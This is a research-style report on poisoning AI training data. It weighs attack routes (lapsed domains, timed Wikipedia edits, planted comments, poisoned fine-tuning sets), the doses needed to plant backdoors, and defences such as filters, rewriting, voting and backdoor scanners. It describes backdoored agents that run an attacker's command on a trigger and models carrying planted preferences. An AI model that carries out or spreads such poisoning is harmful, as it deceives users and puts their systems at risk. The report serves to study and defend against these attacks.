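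Neither attack noticeably changed the model's precision or recall. The researchers could detect both attacks by comparing how the old and new models scored legitimate mail. But when they set the date a year ahead, no test detected the poison.

Trusted labels are useful mainly in fine-tuning, when developers can have experts check example answers and ratings. In pretraining, a model learns by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and nobody labels each page as honest or hostile. Even correct labels would not fully protect a model, as the attacks on SpamBayes and Polygraph showed.

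Account histories are also easier to use in fine-tuning. A company that collects ratings can record who submitted each one, limit each person's influence and look for groups that vote together, as mail providers do. Someone who crawls the web usually knows which site a page came from but not the history of everyone who wrote on it. The owner of a gardening blog might notice that a new user has praised Citroën under forty articles, but a corpus builder who collects one of those pages sees only the comment on that page.

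## How hard is it to poison a language model's training corpus?

It is fairly easy to get hostile text into a training corpus, but harder to make the finished model misbehave because of it. How much harder depends on what the attacker wants. In experiments, 250 documents made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but the same number failed to make an AI agent run an attacker's command. The clear successes all come from researchers who poisoned their own models. There is no well-documented case of planted web text harming a deployed language model through its training.

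### Lapsed domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could reliably get material into certain datasets. The paper covers ten collections of labelled or captioned images, which developers use to train models that recognise or generate pictures. Such a collection is usually a list of web addresses with captions, so someone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the images that later users download.

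In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in the LAION-400M collection, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. New collections were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

To see whether anyone still downloaded the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each collection. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their servers returned only an error message. They also altered 1,000 images (0.00025% of the collection) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

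Their other attack targeted Wikipedia, which many language models train on. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could alter an article shortly before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the change even after a volunteer had undone it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. These estimates ignore limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts, so a real attacker would probably have poisoned fewer articles.

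Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be only about 0.004% of that corpus. But English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so an attacker who poisoned 6.5% of them would still have planted roughly 400,000 documents. How serious this threat is depends on whether the share of poisoned documents or their number determines the attack's success.

Dataset publishers have partly fixed the problem with lapsed domains. Six of the collections now include a hash of each image, and the most widely used download program can reject any image that does not match. This check also rejects many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three newer collections appeared without hashes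 even after Carlini and colleagues published their warning. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in Wikipedia's snapshots, but Carlini and colleagues do not report a fix. Common Crawl has no trusted earlier copy of each page to compare with, so hashes cannot show whether a page was already poisoned when it was crawled.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text, which would dilute the same amount of poison further. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns).

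Souly and colleagues tested a simple backdoor that makes a model write normally until a trigger phrase appears, then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. To detect gibberish, they measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

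The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
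| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, but this did not protect the largest model. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered much more than their share. This suggests that the result isn't only due to larger models learning more from each example, which could offset the dilution.

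If this pattern holds, a growing corpus helps the attacker, who has more pages on which to plant text but needs only the same number of poisoned documents. Filters would then have to keep the absolute number of poisoned documents low.

We don't know whether this result holds for the largest current models. Reflection's Beam, for example, trained on about 90 times as many tokens as the largest model in the experiment. The number of documents may also be a misleading measure of difficulty. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, took part in the study and points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make that page longer. It thinks attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the corpus.

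A single long page might not work as well as many short ones. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the model needed more examples in total. They suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in several separate steps. The effect of one long page would therefore depend on how the developer splits and shuffles it.

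The same experiment showed that backdoors can fade. After the model had learned to switch languages reliably, the researchers continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly became less reliable. How quickly it faded varied with how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to explain why. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

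### A backdoor that runs commands

An agent is a model that can act, for example by running commands on a user's computer, so a backdoor in an agent could do more damage than one that makes a model produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in an agent by poisoning only the pretraining data. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

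The researchers trained models of three sizes on web text mixed with poison, then fine-tuned each model on clean data in three stages, using example answers, human preferences and practice tasks. One version of the backdoor was triggered by a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was triggered by a company's name in a file path, which could appear in a user's own request.

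Hu and colleagues tested the finished agents 32 times on each of about 1,000 requests containing the trigger. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once. B stands for billion parameters.

| Amount of poison | Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the corpus | File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.1% of the corpus | Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
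| 50,000 documents | Rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 documents | Rare string | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 250 documents | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 250 documents | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a single attempt, the largest agent produced the command 50.9% of the time. That rate is lower than the highest figure, but it would still be far too high for a real product.

Hu and colleagues' attack failed completely with 250 documents. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because the attacks differed in both the amount of text and the task. Hu and colleagues' figures imply that their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as Souly's 250. Their backdoor also had to produce a specific command and survive fine-tuning. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 of the shorter documents, which contain slightly more text than Souly's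 250. These had a small effect on the largest model, which produced the command in about one attempt in 1,400.

A backdoor that runs commands therefore seems to need far more poison than one that produces gibberish, but how much more is unclear. Results are erratic between 2,500 documents and the 0.1% dose, which was roughly half a million documents. Each model was trained only once at each smaller dose, and even at the highest dose, three runs of the largest model with the rare string gave results between 3.8% and 20.0%.

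It is also unclear from the results whether this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. Half a million documents might be enough for a corpus of any size if the number matters, but if the share matters, an attacker would need about 120 million documents of the same length to poison 0.1% of a corpus as large as Beam's.

At the same dose, larger models were more vulnerable, and Hu and colleagues expect this to continue beyond the sizes they trained. The most effective poison was ordinary prose that described the backdoor as a fact. It worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated the backdoor, by 92.7% to 3.2% for the largest model and the file-path trigger. It is also harder to filter out, because it lacks the special formatting of a sample conversation. The poison did not hurt the models' general ability. On standard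 tests, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%.

### Making a model worse in general

An attacker who wants to degrade a model's overall quality faces a different problem, because here the share of poison does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data containing various shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

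Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

Here *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both constants varied with the model's size and how long it had trained.

Simple theory predicts that *a* is 2. Training moves a model towards the parameters that minimize its error, and a little poison shifts where it ends up by a distance proportional to *ε*. Near a smooth minimum, error rises with the square of the distance, so a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage.

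The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because rare, extreme examples carry a lot of useful information. Ignoring these examples would lose that information, but learning from them also makes a model learn more from the poison. In a simplified mathematical version of training, the best compromise gives *a* = *q* / (*q* + 2) when the model and the data grow together, and *a* = 2 − 2/*q* when data are plentiful. *q* is lower when extreme examples are more common. If *q* is 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33.

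If a filter removes half of the poison, the damage falls by 75% with an exponent of 2, by 60% with 1.33, and by only 34% with 0.6. Partial filtering may therefore help less than simple theory predicts. But adding clean text still dilutes this kind of poison, so an attacker needs much more of it to ruin a large model than a small one.

### Comments that praise a car brand

Changing a model's opinion of Citroën is closer to what spammers and propagandists might want. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker who tries to comment on a random page has a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into the corpus. At that rate, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final corpus, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections.

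Graf's and Souly's results together do not show that 6,300 comments could plant a backdoor. Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of text matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final corpus, which means trying to comment on over 200,000 pages. Graf's comments also contained readable praise for a brand. Nobody has measured how often long passages of gibberish would pass the same filters, and websites may be more likely to delete them.

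Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments change a model's preferences by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Besides Citroën and Renault, they used two other pairs of competitors, including Boeing and Airbus. They gave each model pairs of statements that were identical except that the names were swapped, and recorded how often it assigned the attacker's version a higher probability. A clean model did so about half the time. The table shows the increase in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs.

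| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share of tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The 2.6-point shift that remained in the largest one may be mostly noise, since there were only 20 test comparisons for each pair of competitors and a tenth as much poison left a slightly larger shift, 3.3 points. These figures are for comments laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Comments without speaker labels shifted the largest model by 18.2 points after pretraining, but no shift remained after fine-tuning.

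The highest dose would also be difficult to deliver. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% of its data equals about a million comments. If each page with a comment section has a 4% chance of being included, the attacker would have to post on about 26 million such pages.

Larger models kept less of the poison here but more of it in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which is puzzling. One possible reason is that fine-tuning gives a model plenty of practice in answering ordinary questions, which may weaken a slant in how it answers them. Clean fine-tuning data may never contain a backdoor's trigger, so it would not teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. If this is right, the more visible kind of poisoning is also easier to remove with fine-tuning. But the experiments used different training recipes and the models were small, so the difference could have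 other causes.

### False medical claims

False medical claims could hurt people even if they appeared in only a few answers. Alber and colleagues tested the effect of adding medical misinformation to training data in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they put misinformation into 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but the models' scores on standard language tests did not change.

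A developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem. Alber and colleagues therefore also built a check that compares a model's medical statements with a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The check leaves the poison in the model but can stop some of the harm in subjects with reliable reference data. No comparable database exists for matters of opinion, such as whether Citroën is better than Renault.

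### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Developers usually choose fine-tuning data more carefully than pretraining data, so an attacker's blog comment is unlikely to be included. An attacker might instead work for a company that supplies example answers, or upload a poisoned dataset for others to use.

The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor.

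*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to give a 4-billion-parameter model a backdoor, which would make an agent misuse its software tools when it met a trigger. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. From about 1,000 examples, backdoors commonly took hold. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on random differences between runs, and developers could not have detected the backdoor from the error they monitor during training.

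The attacker also can't use too much poison. *SilentCall* found that clean examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. If the poisoned examples outnumber the clean ones, the model may misbehave without the trigger, and a tester can catch it without knowing the trigger. In a small fine-tuning set, this leaves a fairly narrow range for the number of poisoned examples at which the backdoor works and stays hidden.

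A developer can also inherit poisoning by using someone else's dataset or model. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. npm users face a similar risk. An attacker may find it easier to upload one attractive dataset than to get thousands of comments through a web filter. But the dataset is tied to a named account, and the repository can remove it once somebody notices the poisoning.

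### Campaigns outside the laboratory

Some people already publish material that may be meant for AI crawlers. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin articles in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers think their operators are trying to influence language models, a practice they call "LLM grooming".

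Whether it works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of its test answers. Later that year, a smaller study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found false claims in 5% of answers from four chatbots, and references to Pravda sites in 8%. The researchers thought the chatbots mainly cited these sites when asked obscure questions that few better sources covered. The two tests used different questions, so both results could be accurate.

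Neither test shows that the network has poisoned a model's training. A link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found the article in a live web search. To tell whether an answer came from training or from search, a tester would have to turn off web search and compare the model with one trained without the network's articles, which only the developer can easily do.

Poison Fountain is more open about its aims. The Register reported in January 2026 that the project's anonymous organisers, who said they worked in the AI industry, were asking website owners to feed crawlers code with subtle errors. Supporters have organised on Reddit. Publicity helps the project recruit websites, but it also warns developers, who can collect samples of the poisoned code and search their own data for it. There is no public evidence that the project has made any model worse at programming.

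The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. A backdoor may stay hidden until someone uses its trigger, and a company that finds one has little reason to announce it. Outsiders can seldom check, because most developers do not publish their training data. Carlini and colleagues could check two public image collections for signs that someone had bought lapsed domains to poison them. They found only one suspicious domain in the smaller collection, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. Even that limited search required the original images, or at least a record of what they had looked like.

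## Can poisoned documents be recognised and removed?

Filters can remove gibberish and other obviously unnatural text, but in recent tests they missed most poison written in ordinary prose. Poisoned documents are also so rare that even a very accurate filter would throw out thousands of good documents for every bad one. Developers can also search the finished model for backdoors, which works best when the planted behaviour is simple.

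### One document in four million

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, including 250 poisoned ones, and a filter has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Poisoned documents | Good documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 250 | 999,999,750 |
| Discarded | about 248 | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept | 2 or 3 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one in 4,000 of the discarded documents is poisoned. Reading them all, at a minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The developer therefore has to discard them unread and may never learn that there was an attack.

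For pretraining, this loss of clean documents is usually acceptable, because developers already discard most of the crawl. But a filter that flags unusual strings may remove mostly computer code or chemistry, and a million documents could be everything the corpus has in a small language. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and an expert may have spent an hour on a single example. Developers can tolerate fewer mistakes there, but they can have people check whatever the filter flags.

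Two or three poisoned documents are probably harmless, since even 100 failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker can plant more to compensate for a filter. To get 250 documents past a filter with 99% recall, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000, compared with 625 for a filter with 60% recall. Very high recall therefore gives much better protection, as long as it holds for documents written to avoid the filter.

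### What detectors look for

Quality classifiers select for good writing, so they catch only badly written poison. Graf and colleagues tested a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and it passed with a score about 300 times the minimum for its topic. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived. Survival did not improve significantly, so this kind of revision seems to help an attacker little.

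Outlier detectors look for documents that differ from the rest. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They flag a document if its embedding is far from all others or belongs to a tight cluster of unusual ones. This can expose hundreds of pages of gibberish, but it can also flag a harmless page about roses written in Latin and miss a planted comment praising Citroën, because that comment resembles many honest comments about cars.

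Influence methods estimate how much a document changes a model's behaviour. The spam defence RONI did this by retraining a small filter with and without each message, which would take far too much computation for a language model. Researchers approximate the effect from gradients, which show how training on a document would shift the model's parameters. If the shift would make a particular answer more likely, the document probably contributed to that answer. A developer who notices that a model favours Citroën can use this to look for the documents responsible. But the developer has to know which behaviour to trace, so the method can't find a backdoor whose trigger and effect are both unknown.

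Developers can also use a language model to judge each document. The model can recognise a false medical claim that a quality classifier would accept. But it is usually given one document at a time, and a single favourable opinion of Citroën is not suspicious.

### Filters against ordinary-looking poison

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters could stop a hidden preference from passing from one model to another. They told a "teacher" model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to about 52,000 everyday requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to praise it. What remained looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. Other models trained on it still began to name the subject as their favourite, while models trained on a clean version almost never did.

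One of the filters, a language-model judge given the subject and an exact description of the attack, flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the subject. A filter that looked for unusual word frequencies did no better, flagging at most 5.4%. These rates are close to those for clean data, so the filters barely detected the poison. The same kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that inserted a conspicuous made-up word.

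The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the trained models, named the favoured subject after each defence. For comparison, the first column shows the effect of removing a random tenth of the examples.

| Favoured subject | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
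| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing more than halved the effect for three of the four subjects, though Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. Paraphrasing worked less well on the larger GPT-4.1, where the preference for Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

Four outlier detectors also failed to stop the attack. The test was difficult because the whole dataset was poisoned, which left no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. This also makes the attack a poor model of what a stranger can do with web comments. In smaller experiments, its success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. The attack is a more realistic threat from a supplier who delivers an entire fine-tuning set.

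In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker with much less control, who contributes a few examples to a training set written by many people. The poisoned examples were sensible mathematics problems, arranged to make the trained model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. With 100 of them, one model repeated 8.4% of those questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poisoning.

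Furukawa and Oprea mixed the 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 good ones. They tried three outlier detectors, each on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together, and a language-model judge, making ten tests in all. The best detector caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Five of the ten tests caught none. The judge, which checked each example's relevance and safety, among other things, caught 4.1%, no better than picking examples at random.

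Even the best detector would have left about 61 poisoned examples. In a separate experiment on the same model, 50 were enough to have a similar effect.

### What rewriting removes

A developer can have a model rewrite documents before training without knowing which ones are poisoned. To test the effect on poison, Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase web pages in passages of up to 225 words, in the style of Wikipedia.

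| Planted material | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Instructions repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger in an unsafe question and answer | 6.7% |
| Unsafe content of the same answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% |

If Souly and colleagues' 250 gibberish documents survived rewriting at the same rate as the random characters, only about three would still work. Rewriting also disrupts backdoors that use readable text, because it usually deletes the trigger but keeps the content meant to follow it.

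These results are for meaningless triggers, such as a random four-letter string, which a rewriting model can delete without changing what the document means. A company's name, which Hu and colleagues used as a trigger, might survive more often because a faithful paraphrase keeps names.

Most of the favourable claims survive rewriting because they are part of what the page says. A model that deleted them would also have to delete honest opinions. Rewriting may even help the attacker by correcting the grammar of a clumsy comment. It can also damage good documents by getting a number wrong or dropping a detail.

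### Guarantees from voting

Partitioning limits the effect of poison without finding it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, list the version that Levine and Feizi published in 2021 among defences that work during training. It has three steps:

1. Use a hash of each document to assign it to one of many slices, so that adding a document does not move any others.
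2. Train a separate model on each slice.
3. Ask all the models the same question and use the answer with the most votes.

Each planted document affects only one slice, so *k* of them can change at most *k* votes. If the winning answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the result is safe as long as:

*k* < (*a* − *b*) / 2

Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether to prune a rose in winter, and 700 vote yes. The margin is 400 votes. Each planted document can change at most one vote, which narrows the margin by two because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. So 199 planted documents cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Researchers call such a defence certified because its guarantee follows from a proof, not from tests against particular attacks.

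This is very impractical for large language models. Withstanding 250 planted documents takes at least 501 models, even if all of them would agree without the poison. Dividing Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens among them would leave each with about 48 billion, slightly less than Graf and colleagues used for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each model would be much weaker than one trained on all the data, and every answer would require running all 501. Two models also seldom write the same paragraph, so the vote works best for questions with a few fixed answers. Partitioning is more practical for small classifiers, such as spam filters.

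Differentially private training, a related approach, limits how much the model can learn from any single example. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, but Goldblum and colleagues note that it also gives some resistance to poisoning, because a few bad examples can have only a limited effect. That protection weakens as the attacker adds more bad examples.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

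*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company secretly wants to be able to get any loan approved.

One method uses a digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. The company adds a check to the model that makes it approve any application with a valid signature hidden in minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. However many test applications the bank submits, it has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. This proof covers a bank that can only query the model. A bank that examined the model's internal structure might find the check.

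Goldwasser and colleagues' other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the full model and its training data. It applies to certain simple networks that use random numbers in training. The company trains the network correctly on the bank's data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

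*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that later proofs cover some deeper networks and image models, and that one holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. All of them assume that the attacker constructs the model's weights. Someone who poisons training data by leaving comments on a gardening blog can't do that. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

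Kaneko (2026) gives a more precise reason for optimism in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. An attacker who poisons data has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers by giving it examples. A defender with the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the poisoning will also fail.

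Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither side's models did better than guessing.

The proof helps only a defender who already has examples of triggers, and a developer who has just trained a model on web text has none. Kaneko also tried collecting them with an automated trigger search. This worked well when the trigger was one secret phrase or a combination of two, but when it required ten phrases together, most attempts to learn the rule from 10,000 examples failed.

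Cohen's theorem does not rule out a virus detector that is almost always right. Goldwasser and colleagues' result is stronger for the networks it covers, because no efficient detector can do meaningfully better than guessing. But the attacker in their result needs control of the training process, whereas anybody can write a virus. Neither proof shows that poisoned web pages are undetectable.

### Searching the finished model

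Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing what behaviour they cause. Models tend to memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poison especially well. The scanner gives the model the special markers that normally structure a conversation, which can make it repeat fragments of its training data. The scanner then tests strings from these fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable.

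The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words could set off the backdoors it tested.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner was less reliable for backdoors that make a model write insecure code, because the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

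It is also uncertain how well the scanner would find poison from pretraining, where the poisoned documents are among trillions of other tokens and fine-tuning follows. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a model of their own, even though they had planted its backdoor by fine-tuning.

Their alternative is to train a second, clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor, so the two models differ most on prompts related to the trigger. One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered it scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and for the other seven backdoors tested the figure ranged from 7 to 205.

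A developer wouldn't know which prompts to try, so the method relies on prompts related to the trigger also scoring highly. They often did, although Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included some of these in their test set. For two of the backdoors, prompts that were close to the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor scored less than one standard deviation above normal.

Khilar looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the model, by comparing the model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from. The method scores each word or word fragment by how strongly the weight changes act on it, then compares the scores with those from several clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the highest-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. An attacker who knew the method defeated it by adding a training penalty that hid the signal, and the backdoor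 remained just as effective.

That attack requires control of training, which someone who plants web pages doesn't have. But Khilar's method also needs a clean earlier version of the model, and if the poison was in the pretraining data, the earlier version has the backdoor too. Khilar tested only small models, and cites TrojAI, a US research programme that found such methods much less reliable on large ones.

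A developer who finds a trigger can search the corpus for it. This would allow them to remove many of the 250 poisoned documents without discarding a million good ones. It doesn't work for every backdoor, because the trigger can be a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a string, as *Lethe* (2025) explains.

### Removing a backdoor after training

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned documents is the surest way to remove a backdoor. Ordinary safety training takes much less compute, but Microsoft cites earlier Anthropic work in which several forms of it failed to remove backdoors.

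More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when its internal activity is disturbed. In the models tested, a targeted version improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that defenders plant a backdoor of their own and use it to remove an unknown one, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms.

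Switching off the part of the model that responds to the trigger may not remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed the switch. Similarly, when Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

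### Which aims are easiest and hardest to catch?

Backdoors that produce gibberish are the easiest to catch. The poisoned documents contain unnatural text, which rewriting almost always destroys. If a few get through and the backdoor still works, anyone who finds the trigger will notice the gibberish.

A backdoor that runs a particular command is harder to catch before training, because Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose. After training, a scanner can look for the fixed command. Backdoors with varied effects, such as writing insecure code, are harder to catch at both stages.

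Belief manipulation is the hardest kind of poisoning to catch in the corpus, because its documents resemble honest opinions and most of their claims survive rewriting. A search for triggers can also fail, because there may not be one. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes this point about poisoning in general. Developers can still ask the finished model for its opinions. When Draganov and colleagues put questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" to a model with a planted love of Reagan, a judge found something odd in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. A mild preference for Citroën would be much easier to miss, especially if the questions didn't cover cars.

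A preference that appears only in a certain context is even harder to defend against. Draganov and colleagues trained models to favour Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped this, and questioning the finished model was much less effective than it had been for a preference not tied to a context. But half of the 50,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, a far larger share than someone posting comments on the web could control.

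## How fast do attackers adapt, and how soon do they see results?

Spammers and malware writers usually get around a new defence within days or months, largely because they can test their work before relying on it. Someone who poisons a pretraining corpus has to publish first and may then wait months for a model to test. The delay gives developers a timing advantage until training begins, but once they release a poisoned model, the attacker has it.

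### Measured adaptation times

These figures measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of the pace.

| Contest | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Malware files | 11 days on average, under half a day for one family | Interval between new disguises of the same program |
| Web addresses serving malware | 36 days on average, 14 hours at the shortest | How long an address worked after one criminal service began using it |
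| Botnet spam | About 4 months | Recovery of spam volume after the McColo shutdown |
| Web spam | Months | Return of affiliate pages after a Google update |
| Office macros | About 8 months | Fall of two thirds in campaigns using macros, from Microsoft's first announcement |
| Windows malware classifier | 1 year | Fall in accuracy score from 0.975 to 0.91 |
| Android malware classifiers | 2 to 4 years | Fall in accuracy score from about 0.97 to between 0.53 and 0.59 |

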